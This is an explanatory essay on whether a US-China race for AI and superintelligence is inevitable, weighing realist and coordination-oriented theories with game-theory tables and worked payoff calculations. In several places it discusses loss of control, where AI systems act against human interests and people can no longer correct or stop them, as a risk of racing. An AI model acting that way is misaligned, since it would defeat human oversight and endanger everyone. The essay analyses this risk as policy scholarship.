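# Is an AI arms race inevitable? Realist and coordination-oriented views

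## What an AI arms race is, and what "inevitable" could mean

An AI arms race is a competition in which states speed up AI development because each fears that a rival will develop it first. That fear is essential to the definition. Two countries that both spend heavily on AI because it earns money are competing, but they are racing only if each goes faster than it would without the other. Almost all of the debate concerns the United States and China.

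Many people in American government and industry think such a race has already begun. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. By September 2026, amid public calls for a slowdown, President Donald Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite both statements and reject what they describe as a wider belief that the race is inevitable. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "inevitable" means, and people use the word for at least three claims.

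The phrase "arms race" fits AI only loosely. Private companies build most of the leading systems, and the same system can write software for a bank or for an army. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, describes several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of five races between the United States and China alone.

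### Anarchy, the security dilemma and realism

Scholars of international relations start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argues that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises because they cannot hand ultimate control of their conduct to anyone else. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, notes that even a government that sincerely wants to keep a promise cannot bind its successors. But Oye also points out that states under anarchy have produced arms control as well as arms races, and tariff truces as well as trade wars. Since anarchy is common to all these cases, it cannot by itself explain why a race happens in one and not another.

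Part of the explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis contrasts this with safety at home, where a person who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British thought it was aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were partly right, but that they often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to British ships.

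The dilemma is worse in some situations than in others, depending mostly on how badly a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait, while one that could not has to react to the first ambiguous sign. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. People arguing about AI also disagree about how much harm coming second would do.

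Realism is a family of theories in which states under anarchy must look after their own security and power. *Political Realism in International Relations* (Korab-Karpowicz, 2026) describes it as stressing competition in world politics, in contrast to liberal theories that stress cooperation. Realists disagree about how much power is enough. Defensive realists, most famously Kenneth Waltz, hold that states seek survival and that grabbing for power often makes them less safe. Offensive realists, chiefly John Mearsheimer, hold that states are safest when they gain as much power over rivals as they can.

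This disagreement bears directly on whether races are inevitable. *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's main book in The National Interest, explains that defensive realists think all states can in principle be safe at once if geography or technology favors the defender, so a violent struggle for security "may not be inevitable." Mearsheimer thinks no state is ever truly secure while anarchy lasts. *Mearsheimer's World*, Glenn Snyder's review of the same book, praises it as a major theoretical advance but finds it too pessimistic about how states behave.

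### What the race is for

States could be racing for military AI of the kind already in use, such as software that guides drones or automates cyberattacks, for AGI, or for superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task. A race in military AI is dangerous, partly because it leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, as Rendall and colleagues note. But a state that falls behind in drones can usually catch up. The claim that no state can safely stop racing holds only if the loser could not recover.

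*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such a prize would have to give its first owner a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. According to the paper, this would require a very fast jump in military capability. If the jump were gradual, rivals could build their own systems and keep rough parity, or see the danger early enough to interfere. The jump would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to coerce. Superintelligence is the clearest candidate for such a prize. AGI is a weaker one, since a country might gain more from spreading it through its economy than from building it first, as happened with earlier industrial technologies.

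AGI matters to the argument mainly because it could lead quickly to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues describe a process in which AI systems that can do AI research help to build better systems, which do the research better still. They and others call this an intelligence explosion. If it happens, a lead of a few months at the stage of AGI could grow much larger. Sceptics answer that procurement and production would still take time, however brilliant the ideas and whoever has them. The case for an unavoidable race therefore rests on assumptions about a technology that does not yet exist. Someone who rejects those assumptions can still worry about military AI without believing that anything forces states to race for it.

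### Restraint and racing as a game

Game theory helps here because people who use it must state exactly what they think each side wants. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or to hold back. Each state faces four outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. What the states choose then depends on how each ranks these outcomes.

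In the prisoner's dilemma, each state's first choice is to race while the other holds back. Its second choice is for both to hold back, its third is for both to race, and its last is to hold back while the other races. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet.

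In the trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt or assurance game, the top two preferences switch places, so each side ranks mutual restraint first and racing alone second. In Rousseau's story, hunters who stay at their posts will catch a stag together, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will still go for the rabbit.

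In the table 4 stands for a state's best outcome and 1 for its worst, and A's ranking comes first in each pair.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: B holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: B races | Trust dilemma: B holds back | Trust dilemma: B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is unstable because either side can move from 3 to 4 by starting to race. Mutual racing is stable because a side that stops alone drops from 2 to 1, and it is the only stable outcome. In the trust dilemma, mutual racing is stable for the same reason, but so is mutual restraint, because a state that breaks it falls from 4 to 3. Which of the two outcomes the states reach depends on what each expects of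 the other, and Jervis shows how easily distrust can grow. A player who voices a suspicion that others will defect makes them more likely to do so, which makes the suspicion more reasonable.

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives the order of preferences as that of the prisoner's dilemma with the last two places reversed: racing alone, mutual restraint, holding back alone, and mutual racing. Chicken would fit AI if both governments thought that a race between them was worse than letting the other side win, for instance because a race would probably end in loss of control, where AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. In the stable outcomes, one side races and the other gives way. Each side therefore has a reason to convince the other that it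 will never give way, so a shared fear of disaster does not automatically produce restraint.

Oye describes one more possibility, which he calls deadlock. If both sides prefer racing to mutual restraint, an agreement would serve no common interest, and conflict is inevitable because both want it. Citing Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, he warns that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are often poor models of real conflicts. He advises analysts who see a race to check for deadlock before asking why two states failed to reach a bargain that both wanted.

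Researchers disagree about which game fits AI. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the answer depends on whether the gain from being first outweighs the risks that a rushed AGI would impose on everyone.

Leaving out a possible outcome can also easily bias the answer. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson compared three cases. If only Britain built a line, Britain would gain. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and end up where they started. He concluded that Britain should build, without considering the case in which neither country did.

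### Three meanings of "inevitable"

The most ambitious claim is that the international system forces states to race, whatever their leaders want. On this view, a different president or party secretary would change little beyond rhetoric. Defenders of this claim have to show that any state in this position would rank the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

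A weaker claim is that a race is stable once both sides are in it, meaning that neither gains by stopping alone. This holds in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, so it leaves open whether the two sides could stop together or could have avoided starting.

The remaining claim is a forecast that a race is the most likely outcome. This claim doesn't depend on a theory of the international system, because a race could also be likely if companies lobby for it or if each government misreads the other. A forecast needs a date and a definition of a race, but people who call the race inevitable seldom give either.

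Ordinary statements of inevitability tend to blur the three meanings. Hunter Ash wrote on social media in 2026, "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to." A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes the passage in order to dispute it. Ash could mean compulsion or only stability. Rendall and colleagues' example of the inevitability narrative is the political scientist Graham Allison, who predicts that AI will stay at the forefront of a historic rivalry that the United States can win. Taken by itself, that is a forecast with some encouragement, and it does not commit Allison to the view that restraint is impossible.

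These claims should be kept separate because evidence against one may not count against the others. If the forum post is right that the AI race becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of catastrophe is high enough, then anarchy doesn't compel the two states to race, because mutual restraint would also be stable. The claim that racing is stable would still hold, since mutual racing is an equilibrium in a trust dilemma too. The forecast that they will race may also barely change if Washington and Beijing continue to distrust each other.

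Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the view that states are compelled to race. Katzke and Futerman note that the argument for racing assumes well-informed states, so its defenders can reply that Chinese leaders have not yet grasped the stakes. The finding also makes a near-term race look less likely, but it has no bearing on whether two states could stop racing once they had begun, and Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could push China into one.

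Whether a race happens also would not settle whether states are compelled to race. If AI progress stalled and no race took place, the forecast would be wrong, but a believer in compulsion could fairly say that states race only for prizes within reach. A full race would not prove compulsion either, because two governments in deadlock, or two that followed Nicholson's advice, would behave the same way.

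The realist and coordination-oriented camps overlap. Katzke and Futerman assume defensive realism, in which states put their own survival first, and conclude that the United States and China can cooperate. They also describe advocates of racing who accept that a race would be very harmful and favor winning it only because they think cooperation is extremely unlikely. Because these advocates rely on a forecast, better prospects for an agreement ought to change their minds, though they would not sway someone who believes that states are compelled to race.

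Some supporters of cooperation are just as pessimistic about its chances. Abraham and colleagues want rival states to coordinate, but expect incentives to favor acceleration until someone designs mechanisms for coordination. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI, and two of them instead propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on superintelligence would last, because better algorithms will probably let people build it on widely available hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research, which they think might succeed even if the other initiatives fail.

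## The realist case that states cannot avoid racing

Realists argue that the international system forces states to race over AI. No authority above states can make them keep their promises. No government can be certain what a rival intends, and a rival that means well now may have different leaders in five years. Advanced AI adds to a state's power, and a state that falls behind in it may never catch up. On this view, any state that wants to survive has to develop AI as fast as it can, and both sides race because its rival reasons the same way.

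The realist argument applies even if neither government is aggressive, because the security dilemma also arises between states that want only to be left alone. So evidence that a rival's leaders are cautious or sincere does little to change realists' minds. The claims about anarchy and intentions come from books that Waltz and Mearsheimer wrote long before governments worried about AGI. The argument's claims about AI are newer, come mostly from other people, and are easier to doubt.

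### Why good intentions are not enough

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz borrowed his method from economics. An economist can predict much about a competitive market without knowing who runs the firms, because a firm that ignores its competitors loses money and eventually closes. Waltz thought states were in a similar position, but a state that ignores its rivals risks its independence. As Slenzok explains in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Waltz therefore built his theory around the anarchic structure of international politics and left out what happens inside each state.

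Competition of this kind tends to make states alike. When one finds a better way to fight, the others copy it or become easier to beat. After Prussia and its allies defeated France in 1871, France and Russia both introduced universal conscription. On Waltz's reasoning, Chinese leaders don't have to believe in superintelligence to follow the United States, as long as American forces visibly gain from AI. But this reasoning fits the copying of a method that has already won a war much better than it fits a race to build something that doesn't yet exist.

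Slenzok also criticizes Waltz's school for treating each state as a single actor. That matters for AI because companies build most of it. Two companies competing for customers might advance AI as fast as two frightened governments would, so an observer who saw only the pace of progress could easily mistake the effects of market competition for those of anarchy.

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer starts from five assumptions and reaches a harsher conclusion than Waltz. The international system is anarchic. Every great power has some ability to attack the others. No state can be certain that another will not attack it. Survival is each state's main goal, and states pursue it rationally. He does not assume that states are hostile. But a frightened state cannot know how much power it will need in ten or twenty years, and it is safest when no rival is strong enough to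 threaten it. Mearsheimer therefore infers that it should get as much power as it can.

In a January interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Mearsheimer gave a current example of why states struggle to trust each other. He thinks the United States would benefit from pulling Russia away from China but is extremely unlikely to manage it in the foreseeable future. Even if Moscow trusted Donald Trump, it would have to consider that his successor might be hostile to Russia. An agreement to limit AI would face the same problem, because Chinese leaders who trusted one American president would still have to guess at the views of the next.

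Mearsheimer accepts that rivals sometimes cooperate. In *US scholar*, a China Daily interview (Xu-Pan, 2024), he said that climate change and nuclear proliferation require joint efforts, but that cooperation "will always be subordinated to the competition." During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons while they went on building their own. A realist would expect something similar with AI. Washington and Beijing might agree to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists long before they agreed to limit themselves.

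### Why AI might be worth racing for

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, makes a fairly typical case that AI adds to power. It argues that AI could greatly amplify what a state can do, and that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI, both for its economy and for war. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, is more cautious. He expects AGI to give the nation that develops it some military advantage, but thinks the exact nature of that advantage is uncertain. This uncertainty does little to reassure a realist, since a state that fears for its survival will plan for the worse possibilities.

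Still, states don't have to race for every technology they want. Most great powers have put up with having less steel or oil than a rival. Second place in AI could be intolerable because of the intelligence explosion described earlier, which according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* could give the first nation an expanding lead in both attack and defense. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects those who have superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't."

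Katzke and Futerman also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority." They point out that such statements give China and Russia a clear reason to worry about their security. A Chinese planner could conclude from Amodei's essay alone, without Mearsheimer's theory, that an American lead could be dangerous.

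Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019) applies offensive realism to AI. He thinks AI will very likely be used in war, though he also describes hopes for the technology, from curing fatal diseases to ending war, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. As his title indicates, he attributes insecurity to the structure of the international system. Good principles for AI do not remove that insecurity, because no authority can make every state follow them.

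Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello for the further possibility that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn international anarchy into a hierarchy with itself at the top. In Mearsheimer's world, by contrast, no race is final because the loser can rearm or find allies. Mearsheimer thinks global domination is practically impossible, mainly because armies have such trouble crossing oceans. He makes one exception, which he considers unlikely, for a state that could devastate its rivals without fear of nuclear retaliation. If superintelligence gave a state that ability, the loser would be unable to recover. Under offensive realism, states would then have about the strongest possible reason to race.

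Some people who accept this account of the pressure on states do not recommend racing. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that governments see AI as a means to military dominance and that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change that. But it also argues that a race for dominance endangers every state, and it proposes deterrence instead.

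The historian Niall Ferguson, in *AI and Global Security* (2026), lists possible constraints on the growth of AI, including the supply of elite engineers, public anger about data centers, and the capacity of capital markets to finance up to $9 trillion of spending in five years. He says regulation is not currently one of them in the United States. A realist would expect this, but successful lobbying by companies would also explain it, so it does little to show that anarchy is the cause.

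### When a rival would gain more

Joseph Grieco argued that a deal between states could fail even if inspectors could catch any cheating and each government believed the other's promises. His *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) responded to the liberal institutionalists, who accept that states live under anarchy but think institutions can help them work together. They saw cheating as the main obstacle. Grieco replied that anarchy also leaves states without protection from attack, so a state has to ask whether its partner will gain more from a deal than it does, because the partner could later turn the difference into military power. In a passage reproduced by The Open University, he describes states as "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities."

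Relative gains are what a state gains compared with its rival, as opposed to what it gains in itself. Grieco expressed their effect in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, k measures how much the state minds the gap between them, and U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Suppose a deal would bring the state 3 and its rival 5. If k is 1, the deal is worth 3 − 1 × (5 − 3) = 1, and the state accepts. If k is 2, the deal is worth 3 − 2 × (5 − 3) = −1, and the state refuses, although it would have been better off in absolute terms. The break-even point is k = 1.5.

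Grieco thought that k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, was always above zero but varied widely. He expected it to be higher between old adversaries than between allies, and higher in security matters than in economic ones. He also expected it to be higher for a state whose power was declining or whose rival could easily convert its gains into influence elsewhere. The rivalry between the United States and China over AI has most of these features.

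Each government could think that a pause in AI development would make its own country safer and still reject it because it would help the other side more. Suppose the United States and China are considering an agreement to stop training more capable systems, and inspectors could confirm that both had stopped. If the United States is ahead when the pause begins, the pause would preserve its lead, and China may refuse for that reason. If China could use the time to improve its chips and spread existing AI through its army, the United States may refuse instead.

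In principle, the sides can fix a lopsided deal with compensation. If the rival in the example hands over 1, both gain 4, and the deal is worth 4 to each whatever k is. But they would have to agree on the size of the gap. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that parties will probably disagree about how it affects the balance of power. If each side thinks it is getting 3 while the other gets 5, no payment between them will satisfy both.

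### Snidal's reply, and the case of two states

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that relative gains can block cooperation between two states. But he argued that they generally do little to block it, because their importance falls quickly when there are more than two competitors.

Adding a third state to the example, one that is outside the deal and gains nothing, shows why. If the first state worries equally about both of the others, its rivals gain 2.5 on average, which is less than its own 3, so it accepts the deal at any value of k. Rejecting the deal would keep it from falling behind its partner but would also give up an advantage over the outsider.

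Snidal acknowledges that this part of the reply does not help much if only two states matter. He thinks relative gains in the two-state case are an important justification for treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, but the outcome in the example depends on how a government divides its worry among countries, not just on how many are working on AI. If the first state puts 95 percent of its worry on its partner and 5 percent on the outsider, its rivals' weighted gain is 4.75, and with k at 2 it refuses again. In the interview in The Singju Post, Mearsheimer counted three great powers but called Russia the weakest and put China not far behind the United States in military strength. An American government that saw the world this way would direct most of its worry at China.

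Snidal's other point holds up better. He argues that relative gains matter much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In the earlier trust dilemma, each side gets 4 from mutual restraint, while a side that races alone gets 3 and leaves its rival with 1. Those numbers were only rankings, but if they were amounts, racing alone would be worth 3 + 2k by Grieco's formula, which is more than 4 once k passes one half. Fairly mild rivalry would then be enough to turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But if restraint were worth 10 to each side because it spared both a catastrophe, k would have to pass 3.5. Two bitter rivals could still prefer restraint if both thought they had enough to gain from it.

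The argument continued in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal. Grieco complained that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist arguments instead of confronting them. He found Powell's model more constructive, though he thought it ignored other reasons why states are sensitive to gaps. Powell had argued that a gap is dangerous mainly when the side that gains more could use its advantage to attack without unacceptable losses. Powell's idea seems more useful for AI. While both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons, neither can easily turn a richer economy or better software into conquest, so each can tolerate a gap. If AI threatened those weapons, sensitivity to gaps (Grieco's k) would rise sharply.

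### Why higher stakes can make trust harder

Realists tend to expect a danger as large as superintelligence to drive rivals apart. A state has more to gain by cheating on an agreement when the prize is larger, and its rival has less room to be wrong about whether it will cheat because losing would be worse.

The trust dilemma shows this more clearly than the prisoner's dilemma because both sides in it want restraint. Let p be one state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. If we treat the earlier numbers as amounts and leave relative gains aside, holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above 50 percent.

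Suppose that the state that holds back alone would be permanently at its rival's mercy, and give that outcome a value of −7 instead of 1. The state should then hold back only if it is more than 90 percent sure that its rival will too. If the value is −97, it has to be more than 99 percent sure. The state still likes mutual restraint best, but few governments are 99 percent sure of anything a rival will do. A realist can therefore predict a race without claiming that the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

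Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, draw a parallel with the Cold War, when the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to the other side was worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that similar thinking in an AI race could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

This calculation makes losing much worse but leaves the value of both sides racing at 2. Someone who thinks such a race could end in disaster for everyone would lower that value too, and the state would then need less confidence in its rival before holding back.

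### The step that defensive realists reject

Defensive realists accept Mearsheimer's premises about anarchy, uncertainty and survival, but not his conclusion that a state should get as much power as it can. Waltz thought a state's first concern was to keep its place in the system, and that a state that bids for dominance usually drives others to combine against it. Most of Europe, for example, eventually combined against Napoleon's France. On this view, the United States should make sure China cannot coerce it, but avoid getting so far ahead in AI that China panics.

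Stephen Walt, a defensive realist at Harvard, makes a similar argument about Asia in *Hedging on Hegemony*, an article he discussed on The International Security Podcast. He thinks offensive realists exaggerate how much a country like China has to gain by trying to dominate its region, and he concludes that the United States and China are not destined for war and can keep a peaceful balance of power in East Asia. Mearsheimer still disagrees. In a talk with Joshua Byun that The Singju Post transcribed in May 2026, he argued that the United States has a vital interest in stopping China from dominating East Asia. If Walt is right about China's incentives, the United States has less reason to assume that China would use a lead in AI to try to dominate its neighbors. Jervis and Charles Glaser go further and argue that restraint can sometimes be the safer policy for a state that cares only about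 its own security.

Supporters of an American race for superintelligence usually justify it, as Katzke and Futerman observe, as a way to keep an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage rather than as a way to expand. But the United States would not necessarily have to win to keep a rival from winning, so a defensive realist will ask why parity would not be enough. Supporters must then argue that parity in superintelligence is impossible or would not last.

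Defensive realists are calmer than Mearsheimer largely because they think conquest is difficult, especially against a country with nuclear weapons. If superintelligence made conquest easy for the first state to have it, they would lose much of their reason for calm. They could still object that a state racing to build it might provoke an attack before it finished.

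## The case that shared danger makes cooperation possible

On the coordination-oriented view, rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology when their interests overlap enough, even if they don't trust each other or accept a world government. Some supporters appeal to the good of humanity. Others, more interestingly, start from defensive realism and ask what a state that wants to survive should do if the race itself could destroy it.

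### Jervis's two conditions

After describing the security dilemma, Jervis asks, "why are we not all dead?" He answers that the dilemma is much milder in some circumstances than in others. Its severity depends partly on how badly a state would suffer from being cheated, as in the hydrogen bomb debate. He adds that peaceful states can live side by side more easily when defense has the advantage over offense and when states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

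Defense has the advantage when it is easier to hold territory than to destroy the other side's army and take its land. If a state can offset each dollar of its rival's attacking forces for less than a dollar, each response can be smaller than the buildup that prompted it, and the race slows. Defensive advantage also matters in a crisis, because a state that gains nothing by striking first can wait. Before 1914, most European leaders thought that attackers had the advantage and that the next war would be short. Trenches and machine guns favored defenders and the war was long, but by then the leaders' belief had encouraged arms races and a rush to mobilize.

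When states can tell defense from offense, one that relies on fixed fortifications can protect itself without alarming its neighbors much. Peaceful states can recognize each other, and they get some warning when another state starts buying the means of attack. They can also agree to limit those means. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was then too small to win far from home, and the American fleet had no protected bases from which to attack Japan. Jervis admits that such treaties have been rare.

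He combines the two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States cannot tell offense from defense | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but all may still be able to feel safe |
| States can tell offense from defense | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | Doubly stable |

In this table, Jervis treats nuclear weapons as equivalent to an advantage for defense, even though nobody can defend a city against them, because an attacker would be destroyed in turn. Missiles on submarines make things safer still. They are poor at destroying the other side's submarines, so each side can build more of them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

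AI might undo some of this. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it will favor attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons or find the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear power relies on for retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But a false belief in the power of offense can do plenty of harm, as it did in 1914, and Rendall and colleagues think that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack. Some writers want governments to favor kinds of AI that help defenders, but researchers don't yet know whether anyone can steer the technology that precisely.

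AI also does poorly on the other condition. Katzke and Futerman concede that military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are almost impossible to tell apart, and they don't expect a treaty covering all AI to work. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because building it would require the largest data centers and no country's economy depends on superintelligence yet.

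This distinction differs slightly from Jervis's. Outsiders might be able to tell that a state was building superintelligence without knowing why. A project meant only to protect the United States would look the same from Beijing as one meant to dominate China. If superintelligence favors attackers, a race to build it belongs in the doubly dangerous cell of the table. An agreement that nobody will build it could move both countries to the cell where aggression is possible but gives some warning, because starting a project would then signal bad intentions. The amount of warning would depend on verification.

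### Cooperation as self-help

In "Realists as Optimists" (1994), Glaser accepted that states have to look after themselves but denied that this makes them compete. A state may lose an arms race, so if it would be safer at parity than taking that chance, an arms control agreement is a form of self-help. Realists usually object that the other side might cheat. Glaser thought they were counting the dangers of cooperation but overlooking those of competition. Cheating can give a state a serious head start before anyone notices, but without an agreement the rival is free to arm as fast as it likes.

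Glaser also thought that a state had selfish reasons to make its rival feel safe, since a frightened rival is more likely to act aggressively. Restraint can reassure the rival if the state gives up enough to be believed. For example, giving up a weapon that an aggressor would badly want is stronger evidence of peaceful intentions than a friendly speech.

Glaser (2012) later argued that a state's choice should depend on its motives, its material position and what it knows about its rival. Material position includes power, but he calls it a grave mistake to consider power alone, because oceans and nuclear weapons can protect a state from a much stronger one. The United States and China have both kinds of protection. By this reasoning, each can be fairly safe while the other grows stronger, at least until AI threatens its own nuclear forces.

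In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, Glaser argues that arming is the best policy when a state's circumstances call for it, even if war follows, but that a buildup poorly matched to those circumstances makes the state less safe. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) also distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state with military strength, but the same strength may worsen the fear that drives an insecure state. American policy on AI would therefore depend on a judgment about China's motives, and Washington could err in either direction.

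Mearsheimer doubts that states can meaningfully signal their intentions. But in *Realists as Idealists*, his reply to Glaser, Mearsheimer (2011) sets that objection aside and takes Glaser's theory as given. He agrees that the world would be much more peaceful if nearly every state followed it, but questions how to get there. Glaser himself thinks great powers have often behaved recklessly, with Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all starting wars that ended in their own destruction. The first state to take his advice would be surrounded by others that had not. Deterrence works less well against reckless leaders, and allies may arrive too late. Mearsheimer concludes that such a state would be safest if it became much stronger than all the others, and that it should seriously consider preventive war against a rising power.

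The point about reckless rivals is a good one, and it applies to AI. An American president who understood the danger would still have to deal with a Chinese leader who might not, and vice versa. Mearsheimer's remedy is less convincing for AI. A large army helps against a reckless neighbor's army, but it would not protect against a superintelligence the neighbor had built and could not control. Racing to build one's own would add a second source of the same danger. He also doubts that all the great powers would change their minds at once, but with AI, two might be enough for a start if the United States and China stayed well ahead of everyone else.

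### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman address the narrower argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. For the sake of argument, they accept its premises that the first owner would gain a decisive advantage and that rational governments know this, then ask what else would follow.

The first shared danger is war. If superintelligence could take away a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, the United States and China would each see the other's project as a threat to its existence. The side that was behind might attack the other's data centers and chip plants while it still could, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. It might prefer to steal the research, as Soviet spies did with the Manhattan Project. If China can steal an American project's work, the United States loses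 its lead, but securing the project against theft gives China more reason to attack.

A race could avoid the risk of war if China had not realized what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States could try to keep its project secret, but it would have trouble hiding its electricity use, construction and researchers. Or China might decide not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that advocates of racing want to use for safety work.

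Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that anyone who accepts the case for racing should think the risk unusually high. A system strong enough to defeat every army would be a catastrophe if its makers could not control it. To give a decisive advantage, it would also have to improve so quickly that no rival could keep up, which would leave researchers very little time to work out how to control it. Competition would then pull people and money away from that work.

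Even if a state won the race and kept control of its AI, a handful of people would command a system that could overpower any military, including their own country's. They might be a company's managers, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment. A coup would become much easier, and courts and legislatures might have no way to stop it. The usual reason for wanting an American victory is to protect liberal democracy, so Katzke and Futerman think winning could defeat the purpose of the race.

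Realists weigh these dangers differently. War and loss of control directly threaten a state's survival. Concentrated power threatens its system of government, but defensive realists usually count a country as having survived if it stays independent under a different one. Still, a president or party secretary has good reason to fear a small group that could remove them, so the danger could influence leaders even if it doesn't fit the theory neatly.

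Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a project would provoke an attack. They think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is concrete evidence of it, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Katzke and Futerman could reply that leaders who consider superintelligence science fiction won't race for it either. That reply would defend their argument but make it less useful when some officials believe in superintelligence and others don't.

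### From shared danger to mutual restraint

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a shared danger fails to produce restraint. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of keeping control. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous whether China loses control or gains a decisive advantage. Going ahead therefore carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, compared with 20 percent for stopping, so a state that cares about its own survival goes ahead even though this also risks everyone else's.

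Diplomacy could lower the 20 percent chance of a Chinese project. If an agreement cut it to 5 percent, the same calculation would favor stopping. Counting the risk that an American project would start a war would strengthen the case for stopping.

This is why Katzke and Futerman model the situation as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back yields 10p on average, while racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

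That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If holding back alone were worth −97, as in the harshest version of the earlier example, the state would need to be about 92 percent sure that its rival would also hold back. Katzke and Futerman's threshold is low only if a race would be nearly as bad for a state as losing one. They give reasons to think it might be, but a government confident in its engineers and its nuclear deterrent could rationally disagree.

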